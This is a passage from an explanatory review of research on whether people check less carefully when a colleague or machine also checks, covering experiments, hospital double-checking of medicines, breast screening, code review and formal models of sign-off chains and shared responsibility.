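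Cymek suggests that people eased off much more in the simulated chemical works because their heavier workload made it more tempting to leave a task to a partner. But the experiments differed in other ways too. In the chemical task, for example, the partner's alert showed only that something was wrong with a product, so the second checker had to go through all the readings to verify it. A quality director with fourteen files to clear by Friday is more like the people in the chemical works, who had three tasks.

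### Checking after a robot

Another experiment from the same university tested whether people check less carefully when a machine has already checked. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects such as cracks, scratches and soldering faults. As in the mammogram task, the images were blurred and the students sharpened them bit by bit.

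One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked for defects. The students had seen the robot pass a webcam over some boards and could hear it moving behind a partition while they worked, but it inspected nothing. The researchers had scripted the marks to cover all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images and miss five of the 24 in the fourth.

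Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Yet the two groups uncovered about the same share of each board and took about the same time. The researchers proposed that students working after the robot kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it showed. They compared this with an experiment on automated assistance in which people looked at the information that revealed an error and still failed to notice it.

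If this is right, timing an approver will not always reveal that she is loafing. A laboratory head could spend her usual hour on the file and turn every page but take in less of it. Asking the students how responsible they felt would not have revealed their loafing either, because both groups agreed that they felt responsible for the task and their ratings did not differ significantly.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.07, above the usual threshold for significance. The result also depends on five defects. The statistical comparisons of time and area left out the fourth block, which contained those defects, so they show equal effort only while the robot made no mistakes.

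Another possible reason for the misses, besides loafing, is the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare tend to overlook it when it does appear. Students working alone had defects to find throughout the session, but the students who followed the robot saw only defects it had already marked for the first three quarters. By the fourth block they may have stopped expecting to find any others, even if they were as motivated as ever. The same could happen to anyone who checks after a very good colleague, because few errors remain to be found.

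The remedy depends on the cause. Individual feedback should help if checkers lack motivation. If they miss errors because errors are rare, planting some may help more. Airports do this by adding fake threats to X-ray images of baggage.

An earlier experiment with a robot found a weaker effect. In 2020 Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. All three groups filled about as many bags, though people with a robot partner tended to report the least effort. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, describes a related problem in which people follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to think them through. The circuit-board students had a subtler problem, because they had to notice what the robot had left unmarked and nothing on the screen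 prompted them to look for it.

### Why two checkers still found more

In a double search, the pair succeeds if either person finds the target. If two inspectors each find 70% of faults and miss them independently, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so together they find 91%. A third such inspector would raise the total to 97.3%.

Real checkers are rarely independent, but Cymek's pairs came close. In the blinded experiment, people working alone found about 40% of the targets. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together find about 64%, and the combined pairs found 71%. When the first inspector found about four of the nine targets, the second found about two more. The figures were almost the same in the non-blinded experiment. Second inspectors there spent slightly less time searching, but they still had many targets left to find.

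In the 2018 monitoring experiments, both partners checked less, and the pairs did no better than one person. A pair loses its advantage when the partners ease off enough or overlook the same things.

The non-blinded team result needs some caution because it didn't come from real teams. Cymek combined first inspectors, who had found fewer than half of the targets, with second inspectors who thought they were following an excellent colleague. A second inspector who saw the real marks would have noticed many misses. Going by Conte and Jacobs, she would then have had less reason to relax and might have searched harder.

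It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from having a second person, because the pairs spent about twice as long on each image as people working alone. Cymek did not test a lone inspector who searched everything twice, but suggests that participants would probably have found more targets under less time pressure. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of extra time from that of a second person's different blind spots.

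Pairs also raised more false alarms. In the blinded experiment they averaged 3.0 over the session, against 1.6 for people working alone. In the medicine factory, a false alarm would mean holding back a good batch. Cymek concludes that double checks are most useful where individuals miss a lot, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, and where the checkers have no competing tasks. The first two conditions may well hold for a batch of injections, but a quality director usually has competing tasks.

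### How far the results reach

Most of the recent experiments come from one research group in Berlin, which makes them easier to compare, but other groups need to confirm the pattern. The group registered its plans for the mammogram and robot experiments in advance and published the data, which reduces the risk that it picked out favourable results afterwards.

The samples were small, and Cymek sized the blinded experiment to reliably detect large differences between the groups. It could have missed a modest drop in effort, so the absence of a significant difference does not show that blinded checkers never try less hard.

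More than half the participants in the mammogram experiments and all of those in the robot experiment were students. They worked for about an hour, or 90 minutes in the robot experiment, with partners who were strangers to them and did not actually exist. Missing a letter E harmed nobody. Laboratory participants also know that researchers are studying them, which tends to make them try harder, and Cymek expects that loafing could be greater at work. Nurses, radiologists and programmers may check the same kind of item with the same colleagues for years, so they have far longer to learn whom they can rely on.

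These experiments also used at most two checkers. Cymek notes that a third might find more targets but might also increase loafing, and recommends testing this. The medicine factory's chain has three approvers, each with a different job, and the last sees two signatures before she starts to read.

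## Do second checks weaken in hospitals, screening and software teams?

Second checks at work are often weaker than the rules intend, though it is rarely clear that loafing is the reason. At one Australian children's hospital, nurses did nearly all the required double checks but hardly any independently, and the checked doses contained as many errors as the rest. In English breast screening, readers who could see that a colleague wanted to recall a woman agreed more often than readers who could not. Programmers at Meta reviewed code changes faster when the request named one person. Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, these people were doing their own jobs, often with colleagues they knew.

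### When the rules require two nurses

Johanna Westbrook, who directs a health safety research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) relies mainly on two studies she led.

In the earlier study, observers followed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 while they gave 5,140 doses to more than 1,500 children. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked compared what each child received with the child's chart. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and set out the procedure step by step. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of those doses (1.0%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). For the other 231, they did an incomplete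 check or none.

The researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses that two nurses had checked and 71 per 100 among the others. These rates look high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, apart from wrong timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the odds of an error after a double check could plausibly have been anywhere from a third lower to a fifth higher. The comparison group of 231 doses was small, and nurses may have skipped the required check for the doses they felt surest about, which would hide a benefit.

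For another 1,577 doses, double checks were optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The checked doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 against 37, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Only seven of these optional checks were independent, so priming alone cannot explain why the required checks made no measurable difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check. A nurse who asks because she is unsure about a dose gives her colleague something specific to look for, which may not happen when she asks only because the rules require it.

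The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which the researchers estimated at 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. There is little good evidence that this time is well spent. A 2020 systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

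### What happens when the check is truly independent

Because independent checks were so rare on the wards, the Sydney study could not show whether they work. Westbrook's team tested them in a randomised simulation trial, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions. In each session they prepared some sets of drugs with single checks and others with independent double checks. The researchers randomised the order and the drug sets, and planted errors. Over 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to catch a planted error.

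| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Independent double checks caught more errors overall, but only experienced nurses benefited. Early-career nurses did no better with a double check than with a single one, and the apparent drop from 73% to 67% was not significant.

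If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and missed them independently, together they would catch about 89%. The pairs caught 77.7%, roughly half the gain expected from a second independent checker. The same calculation predicts about 86% for experienced nurses, who achieved 82.5%, and 93% for early-career nurses, who achieved 67%. These predictions are rough, since a pair may have combined a novice with a veteran, but they suggest that the second check lost most of its value among inexperienced nurses.

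The researchers looked for loafing by comparing how often each nurse detected errors when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. Early-career nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone. If that ratio applies to the 73% of errors they caught with a single check, they caught about 58% as first checkers.

In Cymek's laboratory experiments, second checkers sometimes eased off but first checkers did not, whereas in the nursing trial the inexperienced first checker did worse. Either checker can relax because someone else is also checking. Blinding the second checker addresses this only for that checker, because the first nurse still knows that another check is coming.

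Loafing is only one possible explanation. The trial measured how many errors nurses caught, not how much effort they made. Early-career nurses may have been nervous in front of a colleague or distracted by the unfamiliar procedure. The comparison also covered only first checkers, so it does not show whether second checkers eased off too.

Westbrook's article gives a bleaker account of the trial, stating that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone, although pairs caught more errors than single nurses did. Both can be true if the 10% refers to each nurse's own detection rate within a pair. The pair's rate matters more to a hospital deciding whether to keep double checks, because it determines how many errors reach patients.

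The trial also gives hospitals reasons to be cautious about requiring independent checks everywhere. An independent double check added about five minutes to each set of drugs, and according to Westbrook the nurses overwhelmingly said that such checks were not feasible on a busy ward. She notes that, when working alone, early-career nurses caught significantly more errors than experienced nurses. Experienced nurses may therefore have gained more from independent checks partly because they missed more errors on their own.

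An older trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018), also found that double checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many. In the simulation, seven of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of 22 pairs assigned to single checks. In some of the double-checking pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along. A nurse working alone might have acted on her doubt.

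### Why nurses skip or dilute the check

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or do not follow double-checking rules. The most common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse to ask. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said that a second nurse was sometimes unavailable.

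Nurses also skip the parts of a check that take the most thought. Observers at a British children's hospital found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps more than 90% of the time, but independently repeated the dose calculation less than a third of the time. In an Australian study, newly qualified nurses double-checked 97% of designated drugs during preparation but only 80% at the bedside, where they had to bring a colleague.

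Trust also affects double-checking. Nurses in an Australian focus group said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurse, which resembles the laboratory findings on partners with good records. Rank can discourage nurses from asking for a check. Junior nurses in New Zealand hesitated to ask senior colleagues because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

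Hospitals that tried to improve adherence to second checks had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. An American rehabilitation hospital gave nurses small stickers for the second nurse to sign, and an audit of the signatures showed that the share of insulin doses with a documented double check rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks. In a Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns, observers covertly watched nurses before and after a programme of lectures, posters and a new written procedure. The share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because nurses could not find a free colleague or did not want to interrupt one. An American children's hospital had more success with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate. Among other measures, staff added the second check to a pause they already took before each procedure. Adherence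 rose from zero to 90%, and the checks caught four programming errors before they reached a patient.

Hospital policies are often vague about what a good check involves. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, and 63% said the check must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do one or why independence matters. The team also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, who help hospitals learn from drug errors, and only two thought practice always followed policy. One officer suspected that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

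In a hospital simulation with planted errors and hazards, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% did so. Yet the same participants found or avoided a median of six of the eight planted problems, so their poor double checks did not mean they were inattentive in general.

Nurses have mixed views. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. While 92% thought that the added safety justified the resources, 28% agreed that the double check was often a superficial routine. About 30% said that some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% admitted that they sometimes did so themselves. Nearly half (49%) agreed that a double check means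 shared responsibility, though this doesn't establish that they felt less responsible, since a nurse could mean that both people are fully answerable. Contrary to what loafing would predict, 66% said that they were especially vigilant when a drug required a double check, because it must then be dangerous.

Schwappach and colleagues also describe a hospital that stopped double-checking. Its nurses had strongly opposed the change, but 18 months later they welcomed single checks and said these made them feel more accountable. Their accounts do not show that they made fewer mistakes.

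### Two readers of one mammogram

Breast screening provides larger numbers and a clearer outcome, because a biopsy can confirm whether a woman has cancer. In many European programmes, two readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

A second reader who doesn't know the first reader's result does find more cancers. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 screens, the first reader alone found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and the two readers together found 7.0. Unnecessary recalls rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. The second reader found 82 more cancers and added 530 unnecessary recalls, or between six and seven for each extra cancer.

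Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, examined what happens when the second reader can see the first one's decision. They used records of 1.12 million women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. The software hid the first reader's opinion from the second for about a third of the women. Disagreements went to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decided.

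When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screen, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if the decision was visible and in 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Seeing the first decision therefore made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but no less likely to recall a woman the first reader had cleared. This looks more like conformity than loafing, because readers who searched less carefully after seeing an all-clear would probably have recalled fewer of these women. The pattern still weakens the system, because a mistaken recall usually bypasses arbitration when both readers agree on it.

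| English centres, after arbitration | Second reader could see the first decision | Second reader blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 33.0 | 30.8 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The difference in cancers found was not significant. Blinding was associated with fewer false alarms, but the centres that used it may have differed in other ways. Their first readers also recalled slightly fewer women, and blinding the second reader could hardly have influenced those earlier decisions. When Cooper and colleagues looked only at the six centres that used both methods, blinding was still associated with fewer recalls.

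An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues discuss, found a larger effect on detection. Blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for non-blinded reading, but it also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. That programme had no arbitration. Blinding produces more disagreements, so its effect depends on how the programme handles them. A sign-off chain that hides earlier opinions from later approvers would also need someone to settle disagreements.

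Blinding also depends on whether the software enforces it. British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

### Asking a team or asking a person

Software teams usually require at least one other programmer to review a change before it enters the product. Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers*, analysed 230,090 proposed changes to four open-source systems, including Android. Depending on the system, 16% to 66% of changes had at least one invited reviewer who never responded. The number of reviewers who failed to respond rose with the number invited.

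The correlation between the number of reviewers invited and the number who did not respond would appear even without a bystander effect. If every reviewer ignored one invitation in five regardless of who else was invited, two invitations would produce 0.4 non-responses on average and ten would produce two. The correlation therefore does not establish that each person became less likely to respond. How often someone had taken part before and how much experience they had writing code were better predictors of whether they would take part. Ruangwan and colleagues also cite interviews in which reviewers gave time, priorities and interest as their main reasons for not taking part.

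Meta ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect. Programmers there often assign a review to a whole team, and Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* that this slowed reviews because no one person was responsible. In a randomised trial with about 12,500 programmers, software picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random and assigned the change to that person. Time in review fell by 11.6%. Meta then adopted the system for all changes assigned only to a team.

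The improvement may not come entirely from naming someone. The software also chose a person who knew the code or its author, so the change may have reached a suitable reviewer sooner. A change at Meta needs only one acceptance to go forward, so a team receiving a request is more like the listeners in the seizure experiment than the approvers in a sign-off chain, who must all act.

Most importantly, the result measures only speed. Rigby and colleagues found no sign that reviewers rushed, but this doesn't show that reviewers caught as many faults. The circuit-board experiment suggested that people can spend the usual time on an item and notice less. Ruangwan and colleagues cite some evidence on quality from other research, which found that files examined by fewer reviewers were more likely to turn out defective. This is only a correlation, and busy teams might both review less and write worse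 code.

### Why loafing is hard to see in the field

A nurse who glances at a colleague's syringe and signs may be loafing or deferring to rank, like the approvers in the medicine factory. She may also have six other patients waiting, or have been interrupted halfway through the calculation. An observer with a checklist would record the same incomplete check whatever the reason.

Some field results point to workload rather than diffusion of responsibility. In the Sydney study, the odds that nurses completed a required double check were 50% higher at weekends than on weekdays. Diffusion of responsibility can't easily explain the difference, because a check needs two nurses on any day, but easier access to a colleague and fewer interruptions can. Comparisons like this show only that workload matters. A nurse with plenty of time may still check less carefully because a colleague is checking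 too.

Randomisation at Meta should have spread busy and idle reviewers evenly between the two groups, so workload is unlikely to account for the faster reviews. The nursing trial compared single and double checks in the same sessions, but in a simulation without the demands of a real ward. No study discussed here both randomised real checks at work and counted the errors that each person missed.

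British researchers are preparing to test the effects of dropping some double checks in hospitals. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year programme, begun in January 2025, to develop a safe way for nurses to check medicines alone. It aims to find out whether fewer double checks would cut costs without harming more patients, and includes observing how nurses double-check now and how many errors occur. Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is the protocol for its feasibility study. If single checks prove as safe, hospitals will have good reason to drop many double checks, regardless of whether nurses had been loafing, overworked or deferring to one another.

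## What do formal models predict when another approver is added?

The prediction depends on what the extra approver is for and how approvers behave. Two slightly careless checkers usually catch more errors than one careful checker, provided they don't miss the same ones. But if each approver weighs the effort of reading a file against the chance that someone else will read it, a long chain can let through more errors than a short one. If a company wants exactly one person to be accountable for every outcome, it can't also require two binding signatures. These are mathematical results, and real sign-off chains only partly meet their assumptions.

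### How much loafing a second checker can absorb

Suppose the laboratory head catches a share d of all errors when she checks files alone. The company adds a second checker of equal skill, both relax, and each now catches only a smaller share, d′. Assume that their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. An error then gets past both with probability (1 − d′)², and the pair catches more than she did alone whenever

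d′ > 1 − √(1 − d)

If one checker catches 70% of errors alone, adding a second who misses errors independently of the first lowers the total caught only if loafing cuts each person's detection rate below about 45%, a drop of more than a third.

| Share one person catches alone | Share each of two must catch to break even | Loss the pair can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 44% |
| 70% | 45% | 35% |
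| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

The better a lone checker is, the less loafing a pair can tolerate before the second checker stops being worth adding. If one person catches 60% of errors, a second is worth adding unless loafing lowers each person's catch rate by more than 39% of its original value. A third checker leaves less room for loafing than the second did. If two people each catch 60%, a third is worth adding only if the extra loafing lowers each person's rate by less than 24% of its original value.

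In the shouting experiment, men who thought they were shouting with one partner lost 18% of their effort. That is about half of what two checkers, each catching 70% of errors alone, could lose before the pair did no better than one of them working at full effort. Shouting differs from checking, but the comparison helps explain how pairs in several experiments found more errors than one person even when the second checker eased off.

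### When both miss the same errors

The formula's weak point is its assumption that approvers miss errors independently. In the 2018 control-room experiments, loafing reduced each partner's detections by 25%, which eliminated the pair's advantage over a lone participant. If the partners had missed failures independently, a reduction of that size would have eliminated the advantage only if a lone participant caught about 89% of failures. Otherwise, the partners must have tended to miss the same failures.

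A second checker adds less when both checkers miss the same errors. Suppose one error in five is in a log so badly printed that no reader will notice it, and the laboratory head still catches 70% of all errors, or seven-eighths of the legible ones. Two such checkers at full effort catch 79%, compared with 91% if all their misses were independent. Loafing can then reduce each checker's detection rate by only 26%, rather than 35%, before the pair catches no more than one checker working alone at full effort.

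The share of the first checker's misses that the second one catches is therefore a more useful measure. The nursing trial allows a rough estimate for early-career nurses. First checkers missed about 42% of the planted errors and pairs missed 33%, so second checkers caught roughly a fifth of what the first had missed. They would have needed to catch more than a third for the pair to match a nurse working alone. The trial was too small for this to be more than an illustration, but any hospital that plants errors could calculate the same figure.

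### The volunteer's dilemma

The break-even formula assumes loafing. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which loafing follows from each person's incentives, and he connected it to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing what benefits all their members. *Let George Do It* presents Diekmann's game as a simple model of this problem.

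In a sign-off chain, the game has n approvers who separately decide whether to read the file. Each approver who reads it loses c. If at least one reads it, all of them gain B, including those who didn't. If nobody reads it, nobody gains anything. B is larger than c, so an approver working alone would always read the file.

B is the value to one approver of having an average file checked, so it depends on how often files contain errors. If reading takes an hour, one file in 100 has a serious error, and shipping it would hurt the approver as much as losing 1,000 hours of work, then B is worth ten hours and c/B is 0.1. If errors were half as common, c/B would double.

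In an equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only her own behaviour. The game has one equilibrium in which all approvers behave alike, and each of them skips the file with some probability q. A reader gets B − c for certain. Someone who skips gets B unless all n − 1 colleagues skip too, so on average she gets B(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). These two amounts must be equal, because otherwise everyone would prefer the same option. Setting them equal gives

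chance that each person skips: q = (c/B)^(1/(n−1))

chance that nobody reads: qⁿ = (c/B)^(n/(n−1))

The table uses c/B = 0.1. The middle columns use Diekmann's assumption that one reading catches every error. The last column is based on each reading independently catching 70% of errors.

| Approvers | Chance that each one skips | Chance that nobody reads | Average number of readers | Errors that get through if a reading catches 70% |
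|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% | 1.8 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% | 2.1 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 | 11.5% |

When one reading catches everything, each new approver makes it more likely that nobody reads. As the chain grows, this risk rises towards 10%, the value of c/B, and the average number of readers levels off at about 2.3. The approvers don't benefit from sharing the work either, because each one expects to gain B − c, the same as if she read every file herself.

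When readers miss some errors, extra approvers are more useful, up to a point. With two approvers, both always read, because a second reading catches another 21% of errors, more than the 10% needed to justify the effort. A third reading would catch only another 6.3% if the other two always read, so with three approvers each sometimes skips. The formula for errors that get through is then the same as before, with c/B replaced by c/(dB). Under these assumptions, three approvers let through the fewest errors, and ten let through more than two.

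### Agreeing on who reads

The game also has equilibria in which the approvers behave differently. If everyone expects the laboratory head to read, she reads because nobody else will, and the others skip because she does. There is one such equilibrium for each approver, and in Diekmann's version each guarantees that exactly one approver reads.

The approvers need to agree on who will do the reading, and a rule can settle this by assigning it to one of them. The rule doesn't have to threaten her, because once she knows the others are relying on her, reading is in her interest. This may partly explain why reviews at Meta went faster when the software assigned them to one person instead of a team.

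Assigning readers has less of an advantage when readers miss some errors. In the example with 70% detection, it is worth having two people read every file but not a third, so a chain with two assigned readers lets through 9% of errors whatever its length. A chain of three or five with no assignments does slightly better, and a chain of six or more does worse. Assigned readers would also get to know their part of the file, which the game leaves out.

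### What groups did in the laboratory

*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But it also found that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers at all, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The researchers could explain this by adding random variation to people's choices. A small amount of variation has a large effect in a big group. If habit or conscience makes each person volunteer at least one time in five, regardless of incentives, the chance that nobody volunteers is at most 11% in a group of ten and about 1% in a group of 20.

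Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play the game once, in groups of three to about 100. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and willingness to volunteer neither rose nor fell steadily as groups grew. Neither result fits the equilibrium.

Formal models predict that adding approvers makes each one do less and makes it more likely that nobody reads the file. The first prediction has better support than the second, which is doubtful, at least for large groups of strangers in a laboratory. But most sign-off chains have few approvers, so random variation in their behavior is less likely to lead someone to read the file. Colleagues who clear files together every week may also learn to predict one another far better than laboratory strangers can.

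### Sharing a reward or a fine

In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's effort is enough. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered jobs in which everybody's effort adds to the result but an employer can see only the total, and argued that such teams suffer from free riding. According to Rasmusen's (1987) summary of the opening theorem, no contract that divides exactly the team's whole output among its members can lead them all to choose the efficient level of effort.

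If an extra hour of careful reading by any one of the three approvers saves the factory €300 on average and takes effort she values at €120, the hour is worth spending. But if the three share the savings equally, she gets only €100, so she stops early. She will read for the extra hour if her own pay rises by the full €300. Giving all three approvers that incentive would raise their total pay by €900 for every €300 saved, which the savings cannot cover.

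Holmstrom concluded that this gives the employer a role beyond supervision, running an incentive scheme that does not balance the team's budget. The same reasoning applies to penalties. If a regulator splits a fine equal to the damage evenly among three signers, each bears a third of the loss from her own carelessness. If each must pay the whole amount, each has the incentive she would have alone, but together they pay three times the damage.

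The theorem assumes that the employer can't see who did what, so pay can depend only on the team's total output (Border, *Moral hazard in teams*). An employer who can measure each person's checking doesn't need a scheme of this kind. This is consistent with Cymek's finding that people who expected individual feedback didn't loaf. Rasmusen begins with a different remedy, taken from Mark Twain's joke that France had hardly any railway accidents because somebody had to hang for each one. A company can only punish the right person if it can find out who that is. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when declaring a single person responsible solves the free-rider problem.

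### Adding guards at nuclear sites

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that adding guards at nuclear sites can lead to loafing, and that each added safeguard can itself cause a disaster. He illustrates the second danger with aircraft engines. A spare engine protects against one that stops, but any engine may also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose each engine stops on one flight in 100 and catches fire on one in 1,000. A plane with one engine is lost on about 1.1% of flights, a plane with two on 0.21% and a plane with three on 0.30%, so the third engine makes flying more dangerous. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any guard might be working for the attackers.

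Ghaffarzadegan simulated what happens when administrators respond to a security gap by hiring more guards. To represent social shirking, the model assumes that guards are fully effective at normal staffing, 70% effective when staffing is 20% above normal, 60% effective at 50% above normal and 55% effective at double. At a site that normally needs 10 guards, 12 would then do the work of 8.4, 15 the work of 9 and 20 the work of 11. Adding two or five guards would therefore weaken security, and doubling the force would strengthen it by only 10%.

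Even so, shirking alone did not make the simulated system backfire. The administrators kept hiring, and security still moved towards its target, so the main result was wasted money. The damage came when Ghaffarzadegan combined shirking with the insider threat. Because each guard did less, the administrators hired more of them, and each new guard was another possible infiltrator. Ghaffarzadegan assumed the effectiveness figures rather than measuring them, so the simulation shows how the effects could interact but not how large they are.

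Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepted that extra guards can cause such problems. But he pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that the arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding guards.

The insider threat applies only partly to approvers. A guard with keys can let an attacker in, but an approver who can only refuse cannot ship a spoiled batch by herself, even if someone bribes her. The only harm she can do alone is to hold back good batches, unless her post gives her more than a veto, such as the chance to remove page 140 before the file reaches the next desk.

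### Two signatures and three endings

Naumov and Tao leave effort aside and study only answerability, using the test of counterfactual responsibility. They draw a procedure as a branching tree. A person is responsible for an ending if, at some point on the way to it, she could have forced a different outcome. They find these points by working backwards from the endings. When it is her turn, she can force a different outcome if at least one of her moves leads to a point from which she can still do so. When it is someone else's turn, she can do so if every move that person could make leads to such a point.

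In a shorter version of the factory's chain, the production manager signs or refuses and, if he signs, the quality director then signs or refuses. Three of the American colonies made laws this way, with the assembly acting first and the king second. If both sign, the batch ships and both are responsible, because either could have refused. If the manager signs and the director refuses, only the director is responsible for holding the batch, since she could have released it. If the manager refuses, nobody is responsible, for the same reason as in the full chain.

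Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, discuss another test that closes this responsibility gap. Logicians call it responsibility for seeing to it. Under this test, the person whose action removed the last chance of a different outcome is responsible.

| What happens | Who could have guaranteed a different outcome | Who removed the last chance of one |
|---|---|---|
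| Manager refuses, batch held | Nobody | Manager |
| Manager signs, director refuses, batch held | Director | Director |
| Both sign, batch shipped | Manager and director | Director |

Under the second test, at most one person is responsible when people act in turn. For a spoiled batch, only the director is responsible, not the manager who signed first.

Mohsen and Naumov also describe second-order responsibility, an idea from earlier work by Shi. It applies to someone who could have ensured that, if the harm occurred, at least one person would be responsible for it. The manager who is first to refuse meets this condition because, if he had signed, the director would have been responsible for any later refusal.

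### Why two vetoes always share responsibility

Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure in which people act in turn, and see what the others have done, can avoid leaving two people responsible for the same outcome only if it is an elected dictatorship. In an elected dictatorship, every path through the procedure reaches a point at which somebody is a dictator, meaning that from there on she can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. The earlier moves may determine who the dictator is.

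The two-signature chain illustrates a key step in the proof. The manager can stop the batch, and if he lets it through, the director can stop it or approve it. Whenever one person can end a procedure with one outcome and another can later choose between that outcome and a different one, at least one possible ending leaves both responsible.

With only two people, the result is stricter, and a procedure that avoids shared responsibility must make one of them a dictator from the start. If every path eventually gives somebody full control, the procedure is a game won by whoever gets control first. In any finite game where two players take turns, both see every move, and one of them must win, one player has a strategy that always wins. That player can take control whatever the other does and then choose the outcome, so she had control all along. The company would therefore have to let either the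 manager or the director decide alone, with the other only advising.

With three people, a procedure can make exactly one person responsible for every outcome without letting anyone control the outcome from the start. Naumov and Tao give an example with an assembly, a governor and a king, which the factory could copy. The production manager sends the file either to the laboratory head or straight to the quality director. If the laboratory head has no concerns, she returns it to the production manager for the final decision. If she has concerns, she sends it to the quality director, who decides instead. But the laboratory head has lost her veto, so if she finds the nine hours on page 140, she can only choose who makes the final decision.

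The theorem does not work in reverse. In Naumov and Tao's model of American lawmaking, Congress is a dictator because it can override a presidential veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for the bill's failure. Giving one person the final decision is therefore not enough to prevent shared responsibility if someone else can also settle the matter earlier.

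Sending the file to everyone at the same time would not remove shared responsibility either. If any refusal stops the batch, all three approvers are responsible for a release whether they act together or in turn. Jiang and Naumov point out more generally that if responsibility is shared when everyone acts at once, no order of acting can remove it. A majority vote by paper ballot does remove it, but then nobody is responsible if all three approvers vote to ship a spoiled batch, because none of them could have stopped it alone.

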